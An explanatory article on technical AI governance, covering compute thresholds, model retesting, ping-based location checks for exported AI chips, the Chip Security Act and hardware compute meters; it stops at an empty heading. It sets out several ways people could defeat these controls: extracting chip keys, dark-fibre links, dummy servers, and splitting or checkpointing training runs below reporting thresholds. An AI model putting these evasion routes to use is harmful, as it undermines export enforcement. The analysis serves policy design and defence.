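# Technical AI governance: the questions governments need technical capacity to answer, from chip controls to repeat safety testing

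## What technical AI governance is and how a policy question becomes a technical one

Technical AI governance is technical analysis and tooling that supports the effective governance of artificial intelligence. Governance here means any way people steer how developers build AI and how others use it, including laws, regulations, standards, company commitments and international agreements. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) gives this definition and lists many of the field's unsolved problems. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the paper in 2025. The field includes engineers who design a chip that can report its own location and analysts who work out how many models a draft law would cover.

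Governments often lack the facts that such a law depends on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts the obstacles policymakers face into gaps in scientific understanding, information asymmetries, market failures, and problems of institutional design and coordination. Technical work mostly helps with the first two. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford scorecard of what AI developers disclose, shows how little outsiders know. In the results presented in *An Overview of Technical AI Governance* (Bucknall, 2025), developers averaged 89 per cent for reporting their models' capabilities, 47 per cent for risks, 31 per cent for mitigations and 15 per cent for impacts. Bucknall acknowledged that the last score may be low partly because nobody has a good way of measuring AI's impacts, so developers may have little to report.

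A dispute in Washington depends on a missing fact of this kind. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips, to stop smuggling to China. In a March 2026 letter, the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that staff of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips and a member of the association, had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relayed the interview from MIT Technology Review. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment, so the account of what its staff said rests on Foster's recollection.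 A vote in Congress cannot settle whether the tracking is feasible, but an engineer with the chip, its firmware (the low-level software on the device) and an accurate clock could get much closer to an answer.

### Three functions and a grid of problems

Reuel and colleagues describe three functions of technical AI governance. It can show where governments or companies need to intervene, for instance by tracking how quickly a dangerous capability is growing. It can help decision-makers judge how well their options would work. And it can provide the mechanisms that authorities use to enforce rules, or that firms use to comply with them or benefit from complying.

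Bucknall recalled that watermarking was hugely popular in policy circles at a time when nobody knew whether a watermark could survive deliberate removal. A watermark is a machine-readable signal that a developer embeds in an AI system's output so that software can later recognise the output as AI-made. The prospects looked especially poor for text, which a user can simply reword. Bucknall describes policy as a "ladder of concreteness" that leads from aims and principles through regulation to technical standards. The principle that people should know when content comes from AI requires no engineering, but a great deal is needed to write a standard that specifies which signal a file must carry and how much editing the signal must survive.

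The survey arranges the field's open problems on a grid of four targets and six capacities. The targets are the parts of AI's production and use that a policy can act on: data, compute (the calculation a model requires), models and algorithms, and deployment. The capacities are things that a government or another interested party must be able to do. Bucknall (2024), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a talk with the same title as the survey, explained that the first four capacities apply to each target, while the other two, operationalisation and ecosystem monitoring, span all the targets.

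| Capacity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Working out what a system can do and what effects it has | Red-teaming a model, that is, deliberately trying to provoke harmful behaviour |
| Access | Letting outsiders reach what they need to examine | Allowing an auditor to query a model without exposing trade secrets or personal data |
| Verification | Checking a claim about a system | Confirming that a developer trained a model on the data set it named |
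| Security | Protecting components against theft, misuse and tampering | Keeping thieves from copying a model |
| Operationalisation | Turning a policy aim into a technical specification | Replacing "very powerful models" with a countable amount of compute |
| Ecosystem monitoring | Following AI development and its effects as a whole | Tracking trends in development across the industry |

Checking a chip's location falls in a single cell of this grid, the verification of compute. Retesting a modified model involves assessment, access and verification, which is one reason a retesting rule is harder to write than a rule on chip location.

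### Chips, models, tests and public bodies

An AI chip is a data-centre processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), that manufacturers build for training and running large AI models. The usual unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb for the compute C that training takes is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model, also called its weights) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers can work the figure out before training starts, and this is much of the appeal of compute thresholds, which bring a model under a rule once its training passes a set number of FLOP.

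A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature in a chip, its firmware or its enclosure that reports or limits how people use the chip. Many such mechanisms rely on attestation, in which the chip uses a secret key stored inside it to sign a statement about its identity or the software it runs. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the statement came from that chip and that nobody altered it. Someone who obtains the secret key could forge these statements, so designers also want tamper-evident hardware, on which interference leaves a detectable trace even if they cannot prevent it.

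Training a large model starts with pre-training on a vast body of text and other data, which gives the model its general abilities. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of data to change its behaviour or skills. Developers use it to make a model refuse dangerous requests. A customer can later use it to teach the model tax law, or to remove the refusals. Someone who changes a model that another party developed is called a downstream modifier. If the developer has published the weights, a downstream modifier can change the model without the developer knowing.

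An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do (its capabilities) or tends to do (its behaviour, including refusals). The results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the model's full ability through prompts, tools or extra training, so Reuel and colleagues treat them as a lower bound on what the model can do. If testers get a model to write a working cyberattack, it certainly has that skill, but a more persistent user may still succeed where testers fail.

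Two of the public bodies that work on these matters are in the US Commerce Department. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers and enforces export controls. The department's AI testing centre, housed in the national standards institute (NIST), makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of national-security risks, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The centre was called CAISI until 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Cabinet Office, studies the risks of advanced AI and tests mitigations. The EU AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists its powers, including evaluating models, requesting information and applying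 sanctions.

### Four questions behind every technical rule

Turning a policy aim into a working rule requires answering four questions: what the authority measures, what level triggers action, who can check the measurement, and what happens if the result is bad.

To enforce a rule that exported chips must stay in the approved country, an authority needs indirect evidence of their location, because no sensor can directly detect which country a chip is in. An inspector can check serial numbers in a data centre, or the buyer can sign a declaration. A trusted server can also time the chip's signed reply to a message and calculate the chip's maximum possible distance from the server, a method known as delay-based location verification. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the text a House committee passed in March 2026 would allow periodic on-site audits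 as well as location signals, and would let the Commerce Department decide which to require.

Each method needs its own trigger for reporting a problem. A timed reply places a chip somewhere within a circle on the map. If the circle has a radius of 500 kilometres and the data centre is 200 kilometres from a border, the reply cannot prove that the chip is inside the country, even when it is. The drafters must therefore decide how much overlap to tolerate and how many missed replies to attribute to a power cut. An audit that finds three chips missing out of ten thousand may have found a theft or a clerical error. The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) lists among the events to report any attempt to tamper with or spoof the location check, and the diversion of a chip to a user other than the one in the licence application. A location check will not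 detect this diversion if the chip changes users without moving.

Inspectors need the host country's consent and the operator's cooperation. Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, points out that "periodic" audits let operators move incriminating equipment out beforehand if they know when the auditors are coming, which is why nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits. Timed signals don't require a visit, but they depend on keys and firmware that the manufacturer controls. Unless BIS has staff who can examine the design themselves, it has to trust the company whose sales it regulates.

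If the result is bad, BIS can fine the exporter. BIS's *News and Updates* record a penalty of about $252 million in February 2026 against Applied Materials, a US maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, for shipping machines to a blacklisted company in China through South Korea. The fine was twice the value of the goods, the most the statute allows. But it came more than three years after the last shipment, and Applied Materials is a large US company that BIS can easily penalize. It is much harder to penalize a shell company abroad that resells a few thousand chips and then dissolves.

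A rule that firms must retest modified models is hard even to write, because the drafters have to say what counts as a modification (ten new training examples, or a thousand?) and which properties the new test should cover. A firm that fine-tunes a model on medical notes will want to know whether the model now reads them better, but a government may care more about whether it still refuses to help someone grow a pathogen.

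The retesting rule must also set a retest trigger and a failing score. The trigger is a condition, such as a date, an amount of added compute or an event, that makes a new evaluation due. Chance complicates the choice of failing score. Suppose the original model refuses 90 per cent of 200 dangerous requests and the modified model refuses 86 per cent of another 200. The margin of error on the difference, at the usual 95 per cent level, is about 1.96 × √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or six percentage points, so the four-point drop may be due to chance. Halving the margin takes four times as many requests, and Bucknall noted that this need for repetition conflicts directly with keeping evaluations affordable. Results also vary with the exact version of the model and the hardware and software it runs on.

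Checking is even harder for an outsider, who must first confirm that the model being tested is the one the firm offers. Reuel and colleagues list tracking model updates as an open problem in verification. When a model's weights are published, the authority may not even know that a modified version exists.

The consequences of a failed test depend on the jurisdiction. The EU AI Office can demand documents, commission independent evaluations and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of global annual turnover, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. CAISI's published mission relies on voluntary agreements and lists no penalties. Neither body can recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

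### Acceptable risk and misleading proxies

A government could answer all four questions well and still not know how much risk to accept. A test can estimate how often a model will help with a dangerous request, but whether a country should accept that rate for the sake of faster medical research is a political judgement. Engineers who quietly choose the pass mark are making that judgement for everyone.

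An authority may also end up enforcing what it can measure instead of what it set out to achieve. Chip export controls aim to keep computing power from certain users, and a chip's location serves as a proxy for who can use it. But a developer in a restricted country can rent time on chips in a third country. If those chips are where their licences require them to be, even a perfect location check would show full compliance. In November 2026, BIS issued an interim final rule on remote access to address this. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in compute thresholds, since compute is an imperfect proxy for risk.

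*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) gives an older example from bank regulation. The Basel II capital rules required banks to disclose their internal risk models and demonstrate compliance, but supervisors lacked the technical capacity to judge whether the models worked. The 2008 financial crisis exposed this gap. The episode supports hiring people who can evaluate risk models at least as strongly as it supports the criticism that technical governance lets compliance crowd out a rule's purpose.

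Measurement can also miss whole areas of use. AI systems were already being used in foreign-policy work, but *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026), a paper for the field's second research workshop, reports that a screening of published work found little on evaluating AI for foreign policy. Most of what it found falls in the assessment row of the grid.

Reuel and colleagues anticipated much of this criticism. They reject techno-solutionism, the belief that technology by itself can fix social and political problems, and Bucknall called the field "merely one component of a comprehensive AI governance portfolio", strictly in the service of political and other solutions. That reply seems sufficient on acceptable risk, since it leaves the choice of pass mark to politics. It is a weaker answer on proxies, because a bad proxy causes harm in everyday enforcement even if its designers acknowledged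 its limits.

In Bucknall's later account of how compute thresholds should be set, technical experts propose ways of counting compute, policymakers look at which models each would catch and reply that they wanted only a handful, and the experts raise the threshold. This exchange has to continue after the rule takes effect, because the people subject to it adapt. For example, the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022 (Tavenner, 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*), and the rule on remote access came four years later.

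## Checking where exported AI chips are

US companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but factories outside the United States make them. A chip often changes hands several times before it is used, for example passing from its designer to a server manufacturer, a distributor, a reseller and finally a data centre. Each sale gives smugglers an opportunity, Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), only a few big distributors handle the trade, but they sell to small resellers scattered around the world.

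BIS loses track of chips after they are exported. Its records come from licence applications and export filings, which show how many chips a buyer has received over time, but not how many are still on site. Certain data centres that BIS has approved in advance must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, but the general record-keeping rules do not cover such logs. Each resale also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for a diversion. Nvidia and the server builders are liable for a later diversion only if they knew what the reseller intended, although they must ask questions about suspicious deals and may not deliberately avoid finding out. A foreign reseller is also liable under US law, but BIS would struggle to examine its records without help from the local government.

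Nvidia used to play down chip smuggling. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that one of the company's systems weighs nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. Carlo Caro compares the two statements in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

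*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, trade data and corporate data to trace the likely paths of restricted Nvidia chips into China, which include purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a deal, reported by Bloomberg, that sent more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company within six months.

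Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. One estimate is that more than 450,000 entered China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which give a minimum count. Researchers at Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security have built statistical models on these cases, but the models also require a figure for the share of smuggling that goes undetected. Feldgoise said it makes a big difference whether that share is 50 or 90 per cent. If the known schemes moved 60,000 chips, for example, the total would be 120,000 at 50 per cent and 600,000 at 90 per cent. Not knowing the share will also make it hard to judge a new rule, because a rise in detected smuggling could mean either more smuggling or better detection.

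### Timing a signed reply

Delay-based location verification, which CSET calls ping-based, works because no signal can travel faster than light. One check has four steps:

1. A trusted server in a known place picks a random number, called the challenge, sends it to the chip and notes the time.
2. The chip signs the challenge with its secret key and sends the signature back.
3. The server notes when the reply arrives and uses the chip's public key to confirm that the signature is genuine.
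4. The server converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, roughly two thirds of the speed of light in empty space. The signal has to go out and come back, so if the round trip takes T milliseconds, the distance d in kilometres obeys

d ≤ 200 × T / 2

A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server. The challenge has to be random because an owner who could predict it could have the chip sign it in advance and have an accomplice near the server send the signature at once. The server uses its own clock for both readings, so tampering with the chip's clock doesn't help.

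The true distance is usually well below the limit because cables seldom run straight, routers delay messages, and the chip needs time to sign. Suppose a chip 300 kilometres away is connected by 450 kilometres of cable and takes one millisecond to sign. The round trip takes 5.5 milliseconds, which shows only that the chip is within 550 kilometres.

Congestion makes the circle larger still. If heavy traffic stretches a 10-millisecond round trip to 14, the limit rises to 1,400 kilometres, and the circle may now include a forbidden country. An authority that treats every such result as a warning will get false alarms. But congestion only adds time, so it cannot make a chip look nearer than it is. The server can therefore repeat the check many times and keep the shortest result, which removes most random delays but not the delay from a roundabout cable route. A smuggler who holds back the reply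 can also only make the chip seem further away.

How precise the timing must be depends on how far the server is from China. Singapore is more than 1,900 kilometres from Hainan, the nearest large part of China, so any round trip under 19 milliseconds to a server in Singapore rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds to rule out China. If the chip took one millisecond to sign its reply, only about half a millisecond would be left for the signal to travel both ways.

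*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), separates finding a chip anywhere in the world from the much easier task of showing that it is outside a restricted country. To find a chip anywhere, several servers have to time signals to it so that software can combine the resulting circles of possible locations, and IAPS lists unresolved problems with doing this securely. A single server close to the data centre can be enough to show that a chip is outside a restricted country. IAPS recommended adding this narrower check to chips as soon as possible and estimated that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That figure seems low for a worldwide system, which would also need staff to follow up the alarms.

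According to IAPS, GPS is usually accurate to between 3 and 100 metres, and methods based on nearby phone masts or wifi routers to between 50 and 500 metres in most cities, compared with 10 to 1,000 kilometres for timing. But a chip that uses GPS reports its own position, and equipment costing about $200 can feed it a false satellite signal. GPS may also fail inside a data centre. An enforcement agency that only needs to know which country a chip is in can accept the lower precision of timing because timing is harder to fake.

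IAPS warns that an owner could beat the timing check with dark fibre, a private line that avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet. This works if the verifier has assumed ordinary internet speeds to get a smaller circle. If the verifier assumes 100 kilometres per millisecond, a chip 900 kilometres away on a straight private line can answer in 9 milliseconds and appear to be within 450 kilometres. Assuming the full 200 would still give the correct limit of 900. Radio links and hollow fibre are faster still, at close to 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a very cautious verifier would use that speed and accept a radius half as large again.

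A successful check proves that a chip is near the server, but a missing reply may mean that the chip is in China, in a crate, in a broken rack or in a data centre that its owner keeps off the internet for security. Avellar and Grunewald note that timing offers little visibility while chips are in transit or storage, before anyone deploys them. If a smuggler diverts a new shipment and never connects it, the chips will send no reply rather than a false reading. To treat a missing reply as a warning, BIS or the exporter needs a register of which chips should be replying, from where, and since when. Rehman notes that the March 2026 text of the Chip Security Act allows but does not require the Commerce Department to keep such a record of every exported advanced chip's location and user.

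### Keeping the key secret

The response time shows only that the device holding the key is near the trusted server. If a smuggler extracts the key from a chip, an ordinary computer near the server can sign the challenges while the chip runs in another country. The replies will arrive quickly with valid signatures, so the check will wrongly confirm that the smuggled chip is near the server.

How much this matters depends on how an attacker extracts the key. If they have to open each chip in a laboratory, the cost may be tolerable for a few dozen chips but prohibitive for ten thousand. A firmware flaw that lets software read the key would be much worse, because the same attack would work on every chip with that firmware.

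*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) proposes identifying the chip by its hardware instead. No two chips leave the factory exactly alike, and a fingerprint is a measurement of the small physical differences between them. A fingerprint should be harder to copy than a number. Their proof of concept re-identified GPUs with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small-scale tests.

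A small test of fingerprints is weak evidence of how well they would work across a worldwide fleet. If any two chips had a one in 10,000 chance of looking the same, a test with a few dozen chips would probably miss the problem, but in a fleet of a million each chip would have about 100 lookalikes. The fingerprint would also have to survive changes in temperature and years of wear. The time taken to measure it matters too, because if the measurement adds 20 milliseconds that the server cannot account for, the circle grows by 2,000 kilometres.

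### Pings and physical inspections

In CSET's 2026 study *Tracking AI Chips*, Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared the main options: physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation by GPS, network-based methods or pings. They judged whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability.

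The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. One likely reason is that every inspection requires people to travel, while an extra ping costs almost nothing once the servers are running. However, such simulations cover only the conditions their builders choose. They cannot show how quickly smugglers would learn to extract keys from a chip that nobody has yet tried to protect for this purpose.

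Detections per dollar also doesn't measure how useful each detection is. A late reply gives BIS a reason to investigate, whereas an inspector who finds an empty rack has evidence to show a court. Feldgoise accepted that pings have "serious limitations" and recommended supplementing them with physical inspections, especially to follow up suspicious results. He expected location checks to deter some smuggling by making it more expensive, but said nobody can know how much. CSET advised BIS to initially let companies use any method that meets the four criteria.

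Avellar and Grunewald considered a wider range of methods, including checks on who buys the chips and what the buyers do with them. They looked for methods that BIS, exporters or accredited auditors could put in place within about a year. Their ratings are as follows.

| Method | What it involves | Maturity | Effectiveness | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Location** | | | | |
| Export documentation checks | Tracing chips through invoices and shipping papers | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
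| On-site inspections | Visiting a data centre and checking its chips | Established | High | Invasive |
| Remote video inspections | Inspecting a data centre by video | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Auditor-directed video walkthroughs | Having staff carry a camera where the auditor tells them | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return requests | Asking a user at short notice to send chips back | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
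| Delay-based verification | Timing replies to trusted servers | Novel | High | Not invasive |
| **User** | | | | |
| Enhanced know-your-customer checks | Investigating a buyer and its owners before the sale | Established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Audits of those checks | Having an accredited auditor review the exporter's work | Relatively established | Medium | Not invasive |
| **Use** | | | | |
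| Line-of-business cross-checks | Comparing the declared use with the buyer's business | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| Compute provisioning audits | Reviewing how much computing power a cloud provider supplies to customers | Novel | Medium | Relatively invasive |

Delay-based verification is the only method rated high for effectiveness that does not intrude on the data centre. But it is "novel", meaning that nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls, so its rating is a forecast, unlike the rating for on-site inspections, which is based on experience. Grunewald also works at IAPS, which had already recommended the method. CSET's similar conclusion is useful support, though it comes from a simulation.

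The two studies disagree about other methods. Avellar and Grunewald rate random return requests highly, but CSET found mail-in inspections, which seem to be much the same thing, not secure enough. Both have doubts about video. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a dishonest operator can stage a scene or use AI to fake a feed, yet they keep video as a cheaper check between visits. CSET would not let a company rely on video alone.

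A criminal case shows how someone can fool even an on-site inspector. In 2026 US prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, including an executive, for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald describe allegations that the scheme replaced servers already on their way to China with non-working dummies that carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection.

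Inspectors normally check a random sample, and the dummies undermine the arithmetic behind it. If 1 per cent of the chips in a large data centre are missing, a sample of n chips includes at least one of the gaps with probability

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which comes to about 63 per cent for 100 chips and 95 per cent for 300. Those odds assume that an inspector can recognise a gap. If a convincing label is enough to pass, the chance of detection is zero however large the sample. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to confirm that the equipment runs, examine stickers for tampering and check the credentials of the company's representatives against those it submitted beforehand. A timed challenge would help here too, because a hollow server has no key to sign with.

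Since each method misses something, Avellar and Grunewald propose layering them. Timed replies would run continuously, video would provide periodic confirmation, and inspectors would visit high-risk sites or places where something looks wrong. This also suits an agency whose resources Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes as "extremely constrained".

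### The Chip Security Act

Since May 2025, Congress has been working on a law to require such checks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to the House's record of the bill. The bill defines a chip security mechanism to include software, firmware, hardware and physical measures. An exporter might rely on company attestations as well as audits and pings, according to Newsroom America. "Attestation" here means a company's own statement, which is much weaker evidence than a chip's signature.

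The committee gave the government considerably more time than the original bill had, as Rehman's comparison of the two texts shows.

| Requirement | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Commerce must issue a rule on reporting diversion and tampering | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
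| Commerce must finish its study of enhanced mechanisms | One year after enactment | Two years after enactment |
| Commerce acts on the study | Must require the mechanisms it finds appropriate | May require them, within two years of the study |

If the law took effect in December 2026 with the committee's dates, basic checks would be due by December 2027 and enhanced ones might not arrive until the end of 2030. Rehman assumes that industry pressure caused the delay and urges the Commerce Department to act well before the deadlines. New chips come out so often that a four-year wait could leave several generations without the stronger protection.

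The reporting duty also changed, and this matters more than the dates. Under the bill as introduced, an exporter had to notify BIS on obtaining "credible information" of diversion or tampering, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. Under the committee text, the duty arises when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination, after a reasonable time for repairs. A chip that doesn't respond can therefore trigger a report, so smugglers couldn't avoid attention just by keeping their chips from responding. The change also makes the false-alarm rate much more important. If exporters check a million chips a day and one in a thousand fails for innocent reasons, someone has to explain 1,000 failures every day. Many failures would also happen at once, because one bad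 network link could disconnect a whole data centre.

The basic requirement is for mechanisms that allow "reliable verification" of whether a chip has been diverted. It does not require a kill switch, so a chip can meet it and still run in the wrong country. Kill switches entered the debate through the study of enhanced mechanisms. The bill as introduced told the Commerce Department to consider features that, separately from locating a chip, check its workload, slow it down or switch it off.

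The Act's language is now part of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text for fiscal 2027 on 8 December 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also carries a water-resources act and a forestry act, so few members will decide their vote on chip tracking alone. Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) reported that the text draws on the Chip Security Act and two other chip-export bills, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the package was due before the House Rules Committee on 9 December, with final votes in both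 chambers to follow. Negotiators can change dates and definitions when they move one bill into another, so the March deadlines will bind no one unless the enacted law repeats them.

### Which parts of the dispute engineers can settle

The Semiconductor Industry Association's phrase "potentially infeasible" seems to conflict with Representative Foster's account of his talks with Nvidia, but the two may refer to different things. Foster recalled that the company's representatives responded to the Act's measures with "yeah, of course we can do this". The association (SIA, 2026) was objecting on 3 March to "blanket mandates" for on-chip mechanisms, whereas the text the committee approved three weeks later also accepts on-site audits, which companies plainly can carry out. Both statements could also be true of the same feature, since a company can know how to build something that nobody has tested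 across millions of chips.

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not elaborate on whether the technology could prevent smuggling. The tool weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible. But customers install it willingly, and tracking that has to work against a dishonest owner is much more demanding and remains untested.

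A trial could answer several separate questions about whether location checks are feasible. Engineers could find out whether chips already in use can sign a challenge after a firmware update, and how long signing takes. They could place servers near a few data centres where the chips are known to be, time replies for a month, and count how often the circle of possible locations crosses a border or no reply arrives. A team playing the attacker could try to extract the keys from a hundred chips, and its costs would show whether smugglers could afford to do the same. Neither Foster's account nor the association's statement includes these numbers.

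The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also asks whether the mechanisms would create new weaknesses for attackers to exploit. A function that only signs a random number exposes much less than one that accepts commands to slow the chip down, but outside experts would need to examine the design to determine how much less.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues more broadly against the bill, first claiming that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale. That criticism applies only partly to delay-based verification, which needs only occasional, approximate checks. The article's objection that location doesn't show who is using a chip, or for what, is harder to answer. For example, an American firm might be using a GPU in Singapore to serve its cloud customers, or a middleman linked to China might be using it to train models. In the House Foreign Affairs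 Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Representative Brian Mast, the committee's chair, said the United States needs confidence that exported chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military". To give him that confidence, BIS would have to combine location checks with the checks on users and uses in Avellar and Grunewald's table, none of which they rated above medium.

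The commercial argument is about how customers will react, and chip engineers have no special insight into that. SIA warned that unproven features could undermine global trust in American semiconductors. Six companies instead predicted that stronger verification would bring more sales and faster export approvals, in a letter to congressional leaders described in NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Both predictions come from companies with money at stake. A trial could establish how many data centres a ping scheme would wrongly flag each month, but Congress and the Commerce Department would still have to decide what number is acceptable.

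## Usage meters, licences and workload checks built into chips

A location check shows where a chip is but not what it is computing, so engineers have also proposed features that measure or limit the computing itself. These would also serve policies unrelated to smuggling, such as a domestic law that requires developers to report large training runs or a treaty that forbids them. In both cases, somebody has to establish how much computing went into a model. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and Britain had all relied on self-reported figures from developers, with no independent technical means of checking them.

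### Counting operations

The simplest proposal is a meter. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a counter records the chip's activity and a protected part of the chip signs the total. A regulator who already holds the chip's public key can then check the signed total.

Ansari compares three places to put a usage counter. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has counters for operations, memory use and data traffic, so adapting them would be cheapest. But Nvidia built them for debugging, and anyone who controls the firmware can access them. The second design spreads about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, which would take up less than 1 per cent of its area. The third puts the counter in a separate processor inside a sealed enclosure. Ansari favours the existing counters for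 domestic rules, where cloud companies cooperate, and the sealed processor where a regulator needs more assurance.

It is less obvious what to count. O'Gara and colleagues relay an argument for counting clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work, because they are easy to track and relatively hard to falsify. But cycles measure time, and chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Take a chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, the figure that Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, uses for an H100. If a training run keeps it 40 per cent busy for 30 days, it performs

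10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 30 × 86,400 ≈ 1.04 × 10²¹ operations

A cycle meter that assumed full speed would record 2.6 × 10²¹, two and a half times too many. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the size at which a US executive order required developers to report until President Trump revoked it in January 2025, would need

10²⁶ / (1.04 × 10²¹) ≈ 96,000 chips

for the month.

Each of those 96,000 meters would read about 10²¹ operations, the same as the meter on a chip that spent the month answering customers' questions, so the regulator needs to know which chips worked on the same model. Adding up one owner's meters doesn't show this. A cloud company with 200,000 equally busy chips performs 2 × 10²⁶ operations a month even if its customers train only small models. And a developer who rents 24,000 chips from each of four companies would appear in each company's records as a customer using about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations,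 well below the reporting line.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes using an interlock, a component through which all data must pass on its way into or out of a chip. Each interlock keeps a log with one line for every chip whose work could have influenced the data it holds.

1. The operator switches the chip off and on to clear its memory, and the interlock opens a new line for it with a count of zero.
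2. The interlock raises that count as the chip works.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock attaches its whole log.
4. The receiving interlock copies any lines it lacks. If it already has a line for a chip, it keeps the higher count.

Adding up the lines attached to a finished model gives the compute that could have gone into it. Keeping a separate line for each chip prevents double counting. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which does 1,000 more and sends everything back marked 3,000. With a single running total, the first chip would add the 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, whereas separate lines give the correct total of 3,000. Petrie and Aarne put the log at about 30 megabytes for a million chips, so the 96,000-chip example would need about 3 megabytes, which is very little compared with the data such chips already exchange.

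Because the log travels with the data, the method should also work across owners, provided every chip has an interlock. The obvious way to cheat is to stop a run just short of the limit, save the half-trained model, and load it into a "new" run as if it were ordinary training data. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could vouch for data from outside, or the interlock could reject large files unless somebody recorded their hash (a short code calculated from a file, which changes if the file does) some months earlier. With a limit of 10²⁶ and a three-month wait, they estimate a cheat would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷.

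A count like this would suit domestic reporting, where the law already requires a number. But it doesn't show what the model can do, because a weather model and a model trained on virology papers can have identical logs. The count also leaves out some of the work behind a model, such as generating candidate training examples that a chip discarded instead of sending on.

### Licences that run out

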